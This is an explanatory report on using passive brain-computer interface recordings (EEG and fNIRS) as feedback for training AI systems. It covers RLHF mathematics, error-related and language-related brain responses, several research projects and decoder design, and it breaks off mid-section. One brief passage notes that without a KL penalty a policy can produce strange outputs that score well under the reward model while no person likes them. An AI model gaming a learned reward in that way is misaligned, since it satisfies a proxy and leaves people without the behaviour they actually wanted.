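# Neural feedback from passive brain-computer interfaces as a training signal for AI systems

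## How AI systems learn from human ratings, and the proposal to use brain signals instead

Neural feedback is information about a person's judgement that a computer extracts from recordings of their brain activity. The person watches a robot at work or reads a chatbot's answer while sensors on their head record how the brain reacts. They do not press a button, enter a score or say anything. A statistical model called a decoder turns the recording into a label or a number, which helps train the robot or chatbot. Neural feedback is meant to change only the machine, unlike neurofeedback therapy, in which patients learn to change their own brain activity.

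Developers already use human judgements to train AI systems, mostly as explicit feedback, which people give deliberately by rating answers, ranking them or choosing between two. Neural feedback is a form of implicit feedback, which comes from reactions that people did not produce in order to communicate. Researchers have also tried using gaze, gestures and facial expressions as implicit feedback. The case for recording brain activity rests on the shortcomings of ratings.

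### How a human comparison becomes a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune them on selected examples of good behaviour. The next step is typically reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce outputs that score well under a model of human judgements. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, a term for any rule that maps situations to actions. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

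The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the one they prefer, which produces a preference pair. Developers use a large collection of these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They then adjust the policy so that its answers earn higher numbers.

Fitting the reward model takes a little mathematics, because the person only picked a winner and never gave either answer a score. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, treats as the canonical basis for reward models. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that a person's choice is a noisy reflection of the two strengths. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

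$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap between the scores moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

Suppose the prompt is a child's question about why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 82% of the time. The training error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer a person actually picks. If the person picks A, the loss is about 0.20 and the scores hardly change, but if the person picks B, the loss is about 1.70 and the correction to the gap is about 4.5 times as large. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the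 same prediction, since the formula uses only the difference. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, a reward model is therefore a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

In the final step, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual restraint on this step, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy diverges from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy can end up producing strange texts that score well but that no person would like. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

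These formulas require a label for which of two outputs was better, and that label can come from any source, not only a mouse click. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ordinary annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and task verifiers as sources. A verifier is a program that checks results automatically, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution.

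There seems to be no public figure for how much of a leading model's training still rests on human ratings in 2026. AI feedback and automatic checks have clearly taken over part of the work. The checks suit mathematics and programming best, where an answer is either right or wrong. Human judgement is harder to replace where no such test exists, as with tone, tact, or whether an explanation helped. It also influences training indirectly, because AI judges have often learned from human preferences. Brain signals, as a new source of human feedback, would therefore have to compete with cheap machine feedback as well as with people clicking on answers.

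### What ratings cost, and what they leave out

Good ratings are expensive to collect. According to *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), a feasibility study from Brandenburg University of Technology Cottbus-Senftenberg and the neurotechnology company Zander Labs, developers screen annotators for traits such as education level, then train or select them until they agree with one another and with experts. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues warn that sustained attention and the demand for expert feedback can overload the human teacher. They add that methods that rely on speech or movement prevent people with motor or speech impairments from influencing how the machine behaves.

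Ratings also contain little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, however long the answers are. An annotator who reads 400 words, winces at one false claim in the third sentence and enjoys the rest gives a single verdict at the end, and the reward model has to infer the problem from thousands of other verdicts. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* objects that feedback arrives only after the complete output and that ratings and rankings do not convey the reasons behind them. The paper acknowledges that AI feedback is already easing the problem of scale, but argues that feedback still lacks density and nuance. This is the better argument for brain signals in 2026, because saving annotators' time matters less when a machine can do much of the annotating.

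Explicit feedback could also be denser. Annotators can mark individual passages as wrong or irrelevant, and Wu and colleagues trained language models on such marks in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). But Santaniello, Russell and colleagues point out in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) that techniques for getting richer feedback tend to demand more mental work from annotators. Brain signals should therefore be compared with these detailed ratings, since they might carry similar detail with less effort.

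Brain signals would share one weakness of ratings, because both depend on the person's judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that annotators work under time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Recording the same person's brain does not obviously help. For example, a reader who does not know that a date is false will not react to it as an error.

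### Passive brain-computer interfaces, EEG and fNIRS

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and passes the results to a computer. The most familiar kind is the active BCI, in which the user deliberately produces a brain state to send a command, for example by imagining a movement of the left hand to push a cursor left. A reactive BCI presents something to the user and records the brain's response. For example, letters flash on a screen one after another, the user attends to the one they want, and the system identifies that letter from the brain's response to its flash. In both cases the user is trying to operate the machine.

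A passive BCI decodes a person's mental state from brain activity that occurs while they are doing something else, without any deliberate attempt to produce it. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of Zander Labs, coined the concept, according to Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, a podcast interview summary. According to the summary, such devices do not read thoughts or an inner monologue. Researchers have used passive BCIs to decode fairly coarse states, including mental workload, surprise and the perception of an error.

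Most of the work on AI training uses one of two instruments. The first is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the tiny voltages that reach the scalp when large groups of neurons are active together. EEG measures timing well. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* used 64 electrodes with conductive gel and took 500 readings a second from each, fast enough to follow a reaction as it unfolds over a few hundred milliseconds. But the skull blurs the signals, which makes it hard to tell where they came from, and blinks and muscle movements produce voltages that contaminate the recording.

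Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen. In the experiments at Tufts University by Santaniello and colleagues, participants wore a headband that shone pulsating infrared light into the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb light differently, so measuring light at two wavelengths shows how the balance between them shifts when the tissue is working. The method tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely. But blood responds slowly, so the signal lags by five to seven seconds. In that time, someone reading four words a second gets through 20 to 28 words. This makes fNIRS plausible for judging a stretch of robot behaviour but poorly suited to judging a single word. Santaniello and colleagues consider fNIRS and EEG complementary and would like to see them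 combined.

### The proposal, in three versions

*Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by the company Zander Labs that still treats GPT-4 as the state of the art, gives the fullest statement of the idea for language models. It proposes "Neuroadaptive Feedback Learning", which is reinforcement learning with measures from a passive BCI in place of manual feedback. Its example is a search drone looking for a missing person. The operator knows the terrain and senses that the drone is leaving the best route, the operator's brain produces an error-related response, and the system corrects the course without anyone touching the controls.

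Zander Labs claims four advantages for the method over ordinary ratings. The first is that evaluators only have to read or watch, with no extra action. The finished system would work this way, as the company imagines it, but a decoder usually has to be calibrated first with labelled examples from the person who will wear the sensors, and providing those can take extra action. In the moral judgement part of *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, for example, participants pressed a button after every statement to say whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure.

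The company also claims that a continuous recording could show how a reader reacted to individual words and phrases, whereas a rating covers a whole answer. The recording could then reveal which words were unexpected, misused or emotionally charged. EEG is fast enough for this in principle, but researchers would also need to know which word the reader had reached at each moment. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* avoided this problem by showing statements one word at a time, but people do not normally read a chatbot's answers that way. Eye tracking would be the natural alternative.

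Zander Labs also argues that brain recordings could show how a person reaches a judgment. A rating records only the final assessment, whereas a brain recording might also capture the first doubt, the reconsideration and the moment of settling on a view. The company adds that several mental states could be read at once. High workload might mean that a phrase is hard to understand, while surprise might flag an unexpected response. Both claims go well beyond the post's data. In its one experiment, people's brain responses implicitly steered a cursor to a target, which provides little evidence about reading prose. A good joke is also surprising, so even a perfect surprise detector would not show whether the system should produce more responses of the same kind.

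Zander Labs has a commercial stake in this approach. It describes itself as a German-Dutch company with more than 35 engineers and scientists, and its business is EEG equipment and adding human brain responses to AI training. According to a company press release, Germany's federal agency for cybersecurity innovation, the Cyberagentur, funds its NAFAS project, for which it has built a wearable system around a 24-channel EEG amplifier. Zander told the Existential Hope podcast, in *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, that this approach was "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The data company Encord, a commercial partner, is more cautious. According to Сизов (2026), in *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, Encord has begun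 using a Zander Labs headset to record the brain waves of people who demonstrate physical tasks for robots. It calls this a trial and wants to find out whether the added data improves robot models before deciding whether to expand.

Computer scientists at Tufts came to a similar idea from robotics and called it "reinforcement learning from neural feedback". Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used the term in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, a short paper published in June that introduced a framework called NEURO-LOOP. The group recorded 25 people with fNIRS while they watched or steered software agents in three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, flying a cartoon bird between obstacles, and moving a cube with a robot arm. A longer paper in November described the framework as "fully implicit", but the researchers had told the passive participants to observe the agent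 and reflect on its performance, so these participants were evaluating on request. The recordings therefore don't show whether someone idly watching the same agent would produce an equally useful signal.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, January 2026), the most ambitious version, proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and image generators, on human brain data. Donoso reasons that everything a person writes or says comes from their brain activity, and that text and ratings capture only a small part of that activity. Brain recordings are an imperfect copy of it, but they may contain information that text and ratings miss, such as hesitation, effort or confidence. Donoso, who also works for the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, offers a theory but no experiment.

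The part of the paper that bears on ratings is called "reinforcement learning from human brain". It takes the objective of ordinary RLHF and adds one term. In simplified notation, training pushes the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

$$\text{total}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \alpha\, b(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y)$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the policy generates for them. The first term is the reward model's score. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, where $d$ is the logarithm of the policy's probability of generating the answer divided by the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The new quantity $b$ is a single number derived from brain activity related to how much a person values the answer, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula is plain RLHF. During training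 the policy will generate far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner or an electrode cap, so Donoso allows for a second model that predicts $b$ for answers no human has seen.

Donoso also adopts a test from Mineault and colleagues, under which brain data could be worth using when it becomes cheaper to collect than behavioural data, or when it holds information that behaviour cannot supply. The first condition looks far off when the alternative is recording a click, so most of the case for brain data depends on the second.

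### The loop and its three uses

Behind the different names is the same cycle:

output → reaction → recording → decoder → training signal → new output

Suppose a chatbot writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A reader who knows this is wrong reacts within a fraction of a second of seeing the last word, and an EEG amplifier records the reader's brain activity. With 64 electrodes each sampled 500 times a second, a 600-millisecond window contains 19,200 numbers. The decoder reduces them to one, such as an estimated probability of 0.7 that the reader noticed an error. Training software converts this estimate into a reward or, in this case, a penalty, and adjusts the chatbot so that it is slightly less likely to name Sydney next time. A mistake at any stage affects the stages that follow, so the chatbot's answer is still penalized if the reader was reacting to a noise in the corridor.

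Some published systems run only part of this cycle. In a 2026 experiment, Santaniello and colleagues trained a simulated robot on existing fNIRS recordings. The participants had watched or steered a different robot and never saw what the new one learned from them. Recorded data is much more convenient to work with, but it contains no reactions to behaviour the robot learns later.

One use of decoded brain signals is to replace ratings, as Neuroadaptive Feedback Learning proposes. This suits robotics best, because a robot acts continuously and stopping to rate each movement would disrupt the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) gives this reason for using error-related potentials, which are EEG responses that appear when a person perceives an error. These responses are involuntary, so the system can collect feedback without interrupting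 the person. Replacing ratings also requires a more accurate decoder than other uses do, because there are no deliberate judgements to correct its mistakes.

A more modest option is to keep the ratings and use the brain signal to adjust them. Donoso's formula does this, and he says explicitly that brain data should complement the data people produce deliberately. For example, suppose two answers have reward scores of 2.0 and 1.8 and neural values of 0.1 and 0.6. If the neural values are weighted by $\alpha$ = 0.5, the totals are 2.05 and 2.10, so the second answer ranks higher. The same neural values would not change the ranking if the reward scores were clearly different, so a moderately noisy signal can do only limited damage. Donoso also suggests using the signal indirectly, by weighting each rating according to signs of confidence in the annotator's brain activity. Santaniello and colleagues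 also add the neural signal to an existing learning procedure, but theirs supplements the simulator's own task reward and involves no human ratings.

The remaining use is to adapt a finished system to its user without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes an image generator of this kind. A classifier estimates from EEG how satisfied the user is with a picture, and the system uses the estimate as it continues to generate. The intended users include people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away speech and movement. For them, the only alternative to a brain signal may be no feedback at all, so a much less accurate signal could still be useful. Training needs recordings from only a limited group of annotators, because a reward model can apply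 their reactions to everyone else, though it can also spread any errors in them. Adaptation requires every user to wear a headset, but a misread reaction affects only one session and doesn't change the underlying model.

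## Brain responses that could carry an evaluation

When a reader sees Sydney named as Australia's capital, the voltage at their scalp changes slightly, and the rest of the feedback loop depends on what that change means. EEG researchers know of several responses that follow errors, surprises, odd words or emotional pictures. Each reflects a process that often accompanies a judgement, but none simply means "good" or "bad", so anyone who wants to train an AI system on one has to know what else triggers it.

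An event-related potential (ERP) is the EEG response to a particular event, such as a word appearing or a robot turning left. It is usually much smaller than the surrounding brain activity, so researchers repeat the event many times, line the recordings up on the moment it happened and average them. Unrelated activity shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 100 repetitions reduce background noise of 10 microvolts to about 1 microvolt. The averaged response is a wave with peaks and troughs, many of which are named for their polarity and approximate timing. The N400, for example, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

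Most of the findings below come from averages like these, but a training signal needs an estimate from a single event. Such estimates are possible for error responses at least. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) reviewed more than a decade of work and found consistent evidence that computers can detect these responses in single trials.

| Response | What sets it off | When and where | What it leaves open |
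|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity (ERN) | Making an error or seeing one | Within 100 ms of one's own slip, about 250 ms after a visible machine error; usually front and centre of the scalp | Whether the person consciously noticed |
| Error positivity (Pe) | Becoming aware of an error | Roughly 200–500 ms; centre of the scalp, towards the back | What exactly was wrong |
| Feedback-related negativity and reward positivity | News that an outcome is worse or better than expected | 200–350 ms after the news; front and centre | How good the outcome is in itself |
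| P300 | A rare, unexpected or informative event | From about 300 ms; strongest towards the back | Whether the event is welcome |
| N400 | A word whose meaning is hard to fit into its context | 300–500 ms; centre and back | Whether the statement is false or only unusual |
| P600 | A grammatical error, or a sentence that needs a second analysis | 500–900 ms; centre and back | Whether the sentence is faulty or only difficult |
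| Late positive potential | Emotionally strong pictures or words | From about 400 ms, sometimes for seconds; centre and back | Whether the emotion is pleasant |
| Prefrontal blood-oxygen response | Mental effort, among other things | Several seconds later; forehead | Which event caused it, and why |

### Noticing an error

Psychologists first found the error responses in people who had made mistakes themselves. In the flanker task, for example, a participant reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row as fast as possible, while the arrows around it may point the other way. The ERN starts at about the moment the participant presses the wrong key, before the screen shows whether the answer was right, and the Pe follows.

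Training an AI system this way requires a brain response to mistakes the person didn't make. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a 2022 review, reports that error-related potentials also arise when people interact with a machine or only watch it. In one experiment the review lists, researchers looked for the response while people judged a robot arm purely by subjective criteria. This is closer to rating a chatbot than the flanker task is, because only the person's judgment defines the error.

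The Pe depends heavily on whether the person notices the error. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, had 32 people use a joystick to steer a cursor in a straight line across a screen. In half the trials, the cursor veered off course midway by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees. Sixteen participants reported after every trial whether they had noticed a deviation. They noticed 37% of the 3-degree errors and 79% of the 6-degree ones. For 6-degree errors, the Pe averaged 1.46 microvolts when they noticed the error and 0.43 when they did not. For 3-degree errors, the averages were 0.47 and 0.12.

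The ERN was less closely tied to awareness. It was larger for noticed errors at 6 degrees, but at 3 degrees it was about −0.12 microvolts whether or not people noticed the error. This experiment gives little support to the idea that neural feedback could catch mistakes that ratings miss by detecting brain responses to flaws people overlook. The missed 3-degree errors produced only a faint response, and the decoder that Liu and colleagues built for the other 16 participants drew its most useful features mainly from the Pe's time window and none from the ERN's. Its output probably reflected mostly errors that people knew they had seen.

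The responses contain some information about how large an error is. In both groups, the Pe grew with the angle of the deviation. In an earlier study, *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, Iwane and colleagues had 16 people do a similar cursor task over three sessions. They found that the decoder's output also varied with the size of the error, but nonlinearly, so a score twice as high doesn't mean the error was twice as large.

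It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond cursors. Liu and colleagues found the early negative wave further back on the scalp than the classic ERN, and suggest that brain areas involved in vision and movement contributed to it. The term "error-related potential" seems to cover responses that differ between tasks, so a decoder built on cursor errors may not detect a reader's response to a false sentence.

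### Is the error response a reward prediction error?

The most influential explanation of the ERN comes from reinforcement learning, the same branch of mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems. It starts from the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) gives a common formulation:

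$$RPE(t) = G_t - V(S_t)$$

Here $V(S_t)$ is the total reward the learner expects from situation $S_t$ onwards, and $G_t$ is the total that follows. Neuroscientists have found signals of this kind in midbrain dopamine neurons and in several other regions.

A learner that waited for the final total would learn slowly, so many algorithms compare successive expectations instead:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

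This version leaves out the discount that algorithms often apply to later rewards. Suppose someone watches a robot reach for a cup, and a successful grasp is worth 1. The viewer thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success, so the expected reward is 0.9. The arm then swings towards a vase, and the expected reward drops to 0.2. No reward has arrived yet, so $\delta$ is 0 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. When the robot then misses the cup, $\delta$ is only −0.2. The signal is larger at the first sign of the mistake because that is when the viewer's expectation falls the most.

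Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that the ERN reflects a negative $\delta$. On their account, dopamine neurons briefly fire less when things turn out worse than expected. Dopamine normally inhibits certain neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The dip lifts this inhibition, and the neurons' combined activity reaches the scalp as a negative wave. The cingulate cortex uses the dopamine signal to learn which of the brain's action systems should control behavior.

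The theory also gives a single explanation for the ERN and the feedback-related negativity (FRN), a very similar response that follows bad news from outside, such as a message that an answer was wrong. Holroyd and Coles had people learn by trial and error which button went with which picture. When a picture always required the same button, the negativity followed the feedback at first, then followed the wrong button press once people had learned the rule. When the feedback was random, people had nothing to learn, and the negativity continued to follow the feedback. In both conditions it came with the first event that revealed the bad outcome, as the equation predicts.

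This theory is encouraging for training AI systems because it connects an EEG wave to a quantity that learning algorithms already use. But that quantity is a prediction error, not a reward, so the response measures how far the machine fell short of what this viewer expected. If the viewer expects a robot to succeed 95% of the time, a failure gives a $\delta$ of −0.95, whereas the same failure gives −0.5 if the viewer expects it to succeed half the time. These expectations will change as the machine improves.

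### Surprise, good or bad

The rival explanation is that at least part of the response reflects surprise. That part would track something like the absolute value $|\delta|$, which grows as the outcome departs from expectation in either direction. *Medial Prefrontal Cortex as an Action-Outcome Predictor* (Alexander and Brown, 2011) presents a computational model in which this part of the brain predicts the likely results of an action and responds when a prediction fails, whether the result is good or bad.

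Ordinary error experiments can't easily separate the two accounts, because errors are usually both unwelcome and rare. A better test also includes unexpected good outcomes. If a robot succeeds when the viewer expects it to fail, the signed prediction error is positive, so the negative wave should shrink. If the wave instead reflects surprise, it should be as strong as after an unexpected failure. Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) compared monetary rewards with painful electric shocks and favored the surprise account in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*.

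The EEG may still contain information about good and bad outcomes. Many researchers now think that the negative wave is a standard response to any important event, and that good news adds a positive wave, called the reward positivity, which partly cancels it. On this view, good and bad outcomes differ mostly in whether the positive wave is present. Both readings may be partly right, since responses to surprise and value could overlap in the same 150 milliseconds of recording. A decoder trained only on rare errors and frequent successes could therefore learn to detect surprise instead of error without anyone noticing, a problem discussed in a later section. Liu and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this problem, since half of their trials contained an error.

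The P300 has the same ambiguity. According to *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller*, it follows unexpected, rare or particularly informative events. In a speller with flashing letters, it marks the letter the user wants, but in someone watching a robot, it might mark the movement they least wanted to see. Some researchers regard the Pe as a P300 to one's own error, since the two are similar in timing and position. The P300 is large compared with other ERPs, but it is still so hard to detect in a single recording that spellers normally repeat the flashes. Repetition wouldn't work well for a chatbot, because a sentence shown many times is no longer surprising.

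### Words, grammar and emotion

The brain also responds to language, and these responses look more promising for chatbots than a reaction to a straying cursor. Kutas and Hillyard discovered the N400, a negative wave, in 1980 using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". The word "socks" produced a much larger wave than a sensible ending did. Every meaningful word produces some N400, which is generally smaller when the word is easier to predict.

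The N400 can also respond to falsehood. In *Integration of Word Meaning and World Knowledge in Language Comprehension*, Hagoort and colleagues (2004) showed Dutch readers sentences about their country's trains, which are well known to be yellow. The false statement that the trains are white produced an N400 about as large as the nonsensical statement that they are sour. A chatbot developer would want a signal close to this, but Fischler and colleagues (1983) found that the N400 does not always track truth. The word "tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" after "A robin is a...", and also after "A robin is *not* a...", where "tree" makes the sentence true. Later studies found that negation can influence the N400 when the sentence is more natural. Still, the N400 appears to depend on how easily a word's meaning comes to mind in its context, and truth is only one of the things that make this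 easier. A new metaphor might therefore produce a larger N400 than a familiar but false cliché.

The P600 comes later and is mostly a response to structure. Osterhout and Holcomb described it in 1992 for words that break the grammar of a sentence. Grammatical sentences also produce it if they lead the reader to misread their structure at first, and so do some with an absurd meaning, such as one in which a meal devours somebody. Language models in 2026 rarely make grammatical mistakes, so a P600 to their text would more often point to a tangled sentence. That could be useful, but a carefully qualified legal sentence might produce one as well.

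The late positive potential is a long, slow brain wave that grows larger in response to emotional material. It is larger for both pictures of mutilated bodies and erotic pictures than for pictures of household objects, so it indicates how much something grips the viewer far better than whether they like it. It can still be part of a response that reflects something like an opinion. In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum and colleagues (2009) recorded EEG from people with opposed ethical views while they read survey statements on subjects such as euthanasia. Words that clashed with the reader's own values changed the EEG within about a quarter of a second, and the effects included a larger late positivity. The word itself cannot explain the difference, because the same word was acceptable to one group and objectionable to the other.

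### Blood flow in the prefrontal cortex

The fNIRS headbands used by Santaniello and colleagues record from the prefrontal cortex, which is active in planning, holding things in memory and resolving conflicts. A rise in oxygen might therefore come from following a good manoeuvre as easily as from puzzling over a bad one. Blood flow in the scalp can also add to the signal. Each response unfolds over several seconds, so responses to successive events overlap.

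Other parts of the brain are more closely connected with value. Donoso points to the ventral striatum, which takes part in reward prediction, and to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity reflects the value of a chosen action, the value of the rule a person is following and their confidence in that rule. He sees an opportunity in these higher-level valuations because robotics researchers have used error and reward signals from EEG but have apparently done little with them. Wearable sensors reach both regions poorly. The striatum lies deep inside the brain and the ventromedial cortex lies on the lower, inner side of the frontal lobes, while light from a headband reaches only the outer layer of cortex. Researchers normally study both regions in large MRI scanners.

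### Neural Value Alignment: a wrong goal or a wrong method

A detected error does not identify what the machine should change. If a person's brain produces an error signal when a robot picks up a cup, the person may not have wanted a drink, or may have wanted one from the bottle. Researchers at KAIST in South Korea and Microsoft Research Asia have tried to separate these cases with a method called Neural Value Alignment. Their paper, with Xin Xu as first author, appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026.

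The researchers look for two kinds of prediction error. They use "reward prediction error" for cases where the AI has misunderstood the person's goal, and "state prediction error" for cases where the AI has the right goal but pursues it in a way the person did not expect. Сизов gives the example of someone who asks for water. An assistant that brings coffee causes a reward prediction error, while a robot that ignores the bottle on the table and sets off for the kitchen tap causes a state prediction error.

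The team recorded EEG from people watching an AI perform tasks. State prediction errors and reward prediction errors produced different patterns, and a third distinctive pattern appeared when both occurred at once. A deep learning model learned to classify these patterns. After a state prediction error, the proposed algorithm keeps the goal and changes the method, and after a reward prediction error, it searches for the right goal again.

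KAIST describes the method as correction in real time, but the evidence it reports for the correction itself comes from simulations. A simulated version that used both signals adapted faster than versions that used one signal or relied on observed behaviour alone, including when the person's goal suddenly changed or some of the neural feedback was missing. Сизов notes that the researchers have not demonstrated the method on a freely moving robot. KAIST's announcement supports the claim that the two errors look different in EEG, but it does not give the number of participants, the tasks they watched or how accurately the model classified their responses. Without these details, readers cannot judge how often the AI would correctly interpret a real person's responses.

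There is also a theoretical worry about the second signal. In the standard theory, a state prediction error is simply one minus the probability that the person had given to what happened:

$$SPE = 1 - p(\text{next state})$$

If the viewer gave the trip to the tap a 10% chance, the error is 0.9. The formula has no term for better or worse, so the error stays 0.9 even if the viewer then realises that the tap water is colder and the robot's idea was better than theirs. An AI that treats every state prediction error as "wrong method" would learn to do things the way people expect. People often want that from a household robot, but it would be a poor rule for a system that is supposed to find better solutions. Distinguishing goal from method is still useful, because a single error signal would leave the AI to guess which one to change.

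### Training changes the response

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a given mistake does not always produce the same response in a given person, which makes all of these uses harder. Both groups practised the cursor task for five days, with 320 training trials a day. The ordinary-training group reported whether the cursor had veered off and learned whether they were right. The other group learned on each trial whether the cursor had deviated and whether a decoder had detected an error-related potential in their EEG. A green circle appeared when the decoder's result matched what the cursor had done, and participants were asked to find a mental strategy that made the circle appear more often. In this report's terms, that is closer to neurofeedback than to a passive BCI.

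| | Ordinary training, day 1 → day 5 | Brain feedback, day 1 → day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-degree errors noticed | 50% → 37% | 31% → 53% |
| 6-degree errors noticed | 69% → 77% | 72% → 90% |
| Pe at 3 degrees (microvolts) | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.64 |
| Pe at 6 degrees (microvolts) | 0.90 → 1.51 | 0.92 → 1.51 |

At 3 degrees, the brain-feedback group improved faster than the other group, and the difference was statistically significant. But it began far behind and ended at about the level where the other group had started, so some of its gain could be recovery from an unusually poor first day. The gap on day 5 fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). At 6 degrees, the groups started level and the brain-feedback group finished clearly ahead, though it did not improve significantly faster. Each person's daily score is based on only eight trials per angle. The study also had no sham condition,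 in which people would have received feedback unrelated to their brain activity, so the different style of feedback may account for some of the benefit.

The researchers predicted that brain feedback would increase the Pe more than ordinary training, but they report that they did not find this. At 3 degrees, the Pe rose significantly only in the brain-feedback group, but the two groups' trends did not differ significantly from each other. At 6 degrees, it rose by about two thirds in both groups. A comment by José del R. Millán, the senior author, could suggest a stronger effect. He told Fierce Biotech that "we help the brain amplify its own marker of conscious error detection", which he said conventional training can't do for very subtle errors.

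The rise in the ordinary-training group matters more for neural feedback, because it happened without anyone trying to change their brain activity. A system that converted the size of the Pe directly into a penalty would, on average, have penalized the same 6-degree error about two thirds more heavily on the fifth day than on the first. An annotator's response may grow in a similar way over weeks of reading one chatbot's answers, as they learn to spot its habits. A stronger response could then mean either that the chatbot has got worse or that the annotator now notices more of its errors.

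A decoder can remain useful despite this change. Liu and colleagues refitted theirs after every run of 32 trials, and the decoders in the earlier three-session experiment transferred well between sessions. The response can evidently grow and still be recognisable. But a response of the same size can mean different things at different times, even in one person, so a project that compares scores over weeks would need to check the scale, perhaps by including the same known errors in every session.

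## Decoding a brain recording into a score

A single EEG response rarely looks like the averaged waves in a textbook. In *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues show data from a person using a brain-controlled typewriter. The voltage at the top of the person's head varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 6.7 to 9 microvolts. The Pe that Liu and colleagues measured when people noticed 6-degree errors was several times smaller than this variation. Researchers can't average a reader's surprise at a chatbot's mistake over repetitions, so decoders combine signals from many electrodes and moments in the same trial.

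### From scalp voltage to a probability

In the error task in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, for example, thirteen people read statements one word at a time. Half of the statements were false, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy". The last word determined whether a statement was true, so the researchers knew exactly when an error appeared. That word stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds.

The researchers first filtered the recording to keep only frequencies between 0.1 and 15 cycles per second, which removes slow drift, mains hum and much of the muscle activity. Blinks remain because they are about as slow as the brain responses. To find them, the researchers used independent component analysis, which separates the 64 channels into sources that each have a fixed pattern across the scalp. A blink produces a source that is strongest just above the eyes. Software labels each source by type,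 such as brain, eye or muscle, and researchers can then rebuild the recording without the unwanted ones.

The team ran its decoder with and without the non-brain sources to check that it wasn't relying on signals from people's faces. During calibration, the decoder beat chance for 12 of the 13 people with all sources included and for 10 with only the brain sources. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the brain.

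This cleaning took place after the session, and one of the filters ran both forwards and backwards through the data. A live system can't do that because it doesn't have the later readings yet. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) use only filters that rely on past readings, and warn that accuracy figures obtained with filters that also use later readings cannot be reproduced in live use.

The researchers next extracted the stretch from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the last word. They had kept 250 readings per second, so this stretch contained 150 readings from each of 64 electrodes, or 9,600 numbers. They divided it into 12 slices of 50 milliseconds and averaged each electrode's voltage within each slice, which left 64 × 12 = 768 numbers, called features. This loses little information, because the N400 and P600 change slowly compared with 50 milliseconds.

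Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then gives every feature a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{error}} - \mu_{\text{correct}})$$

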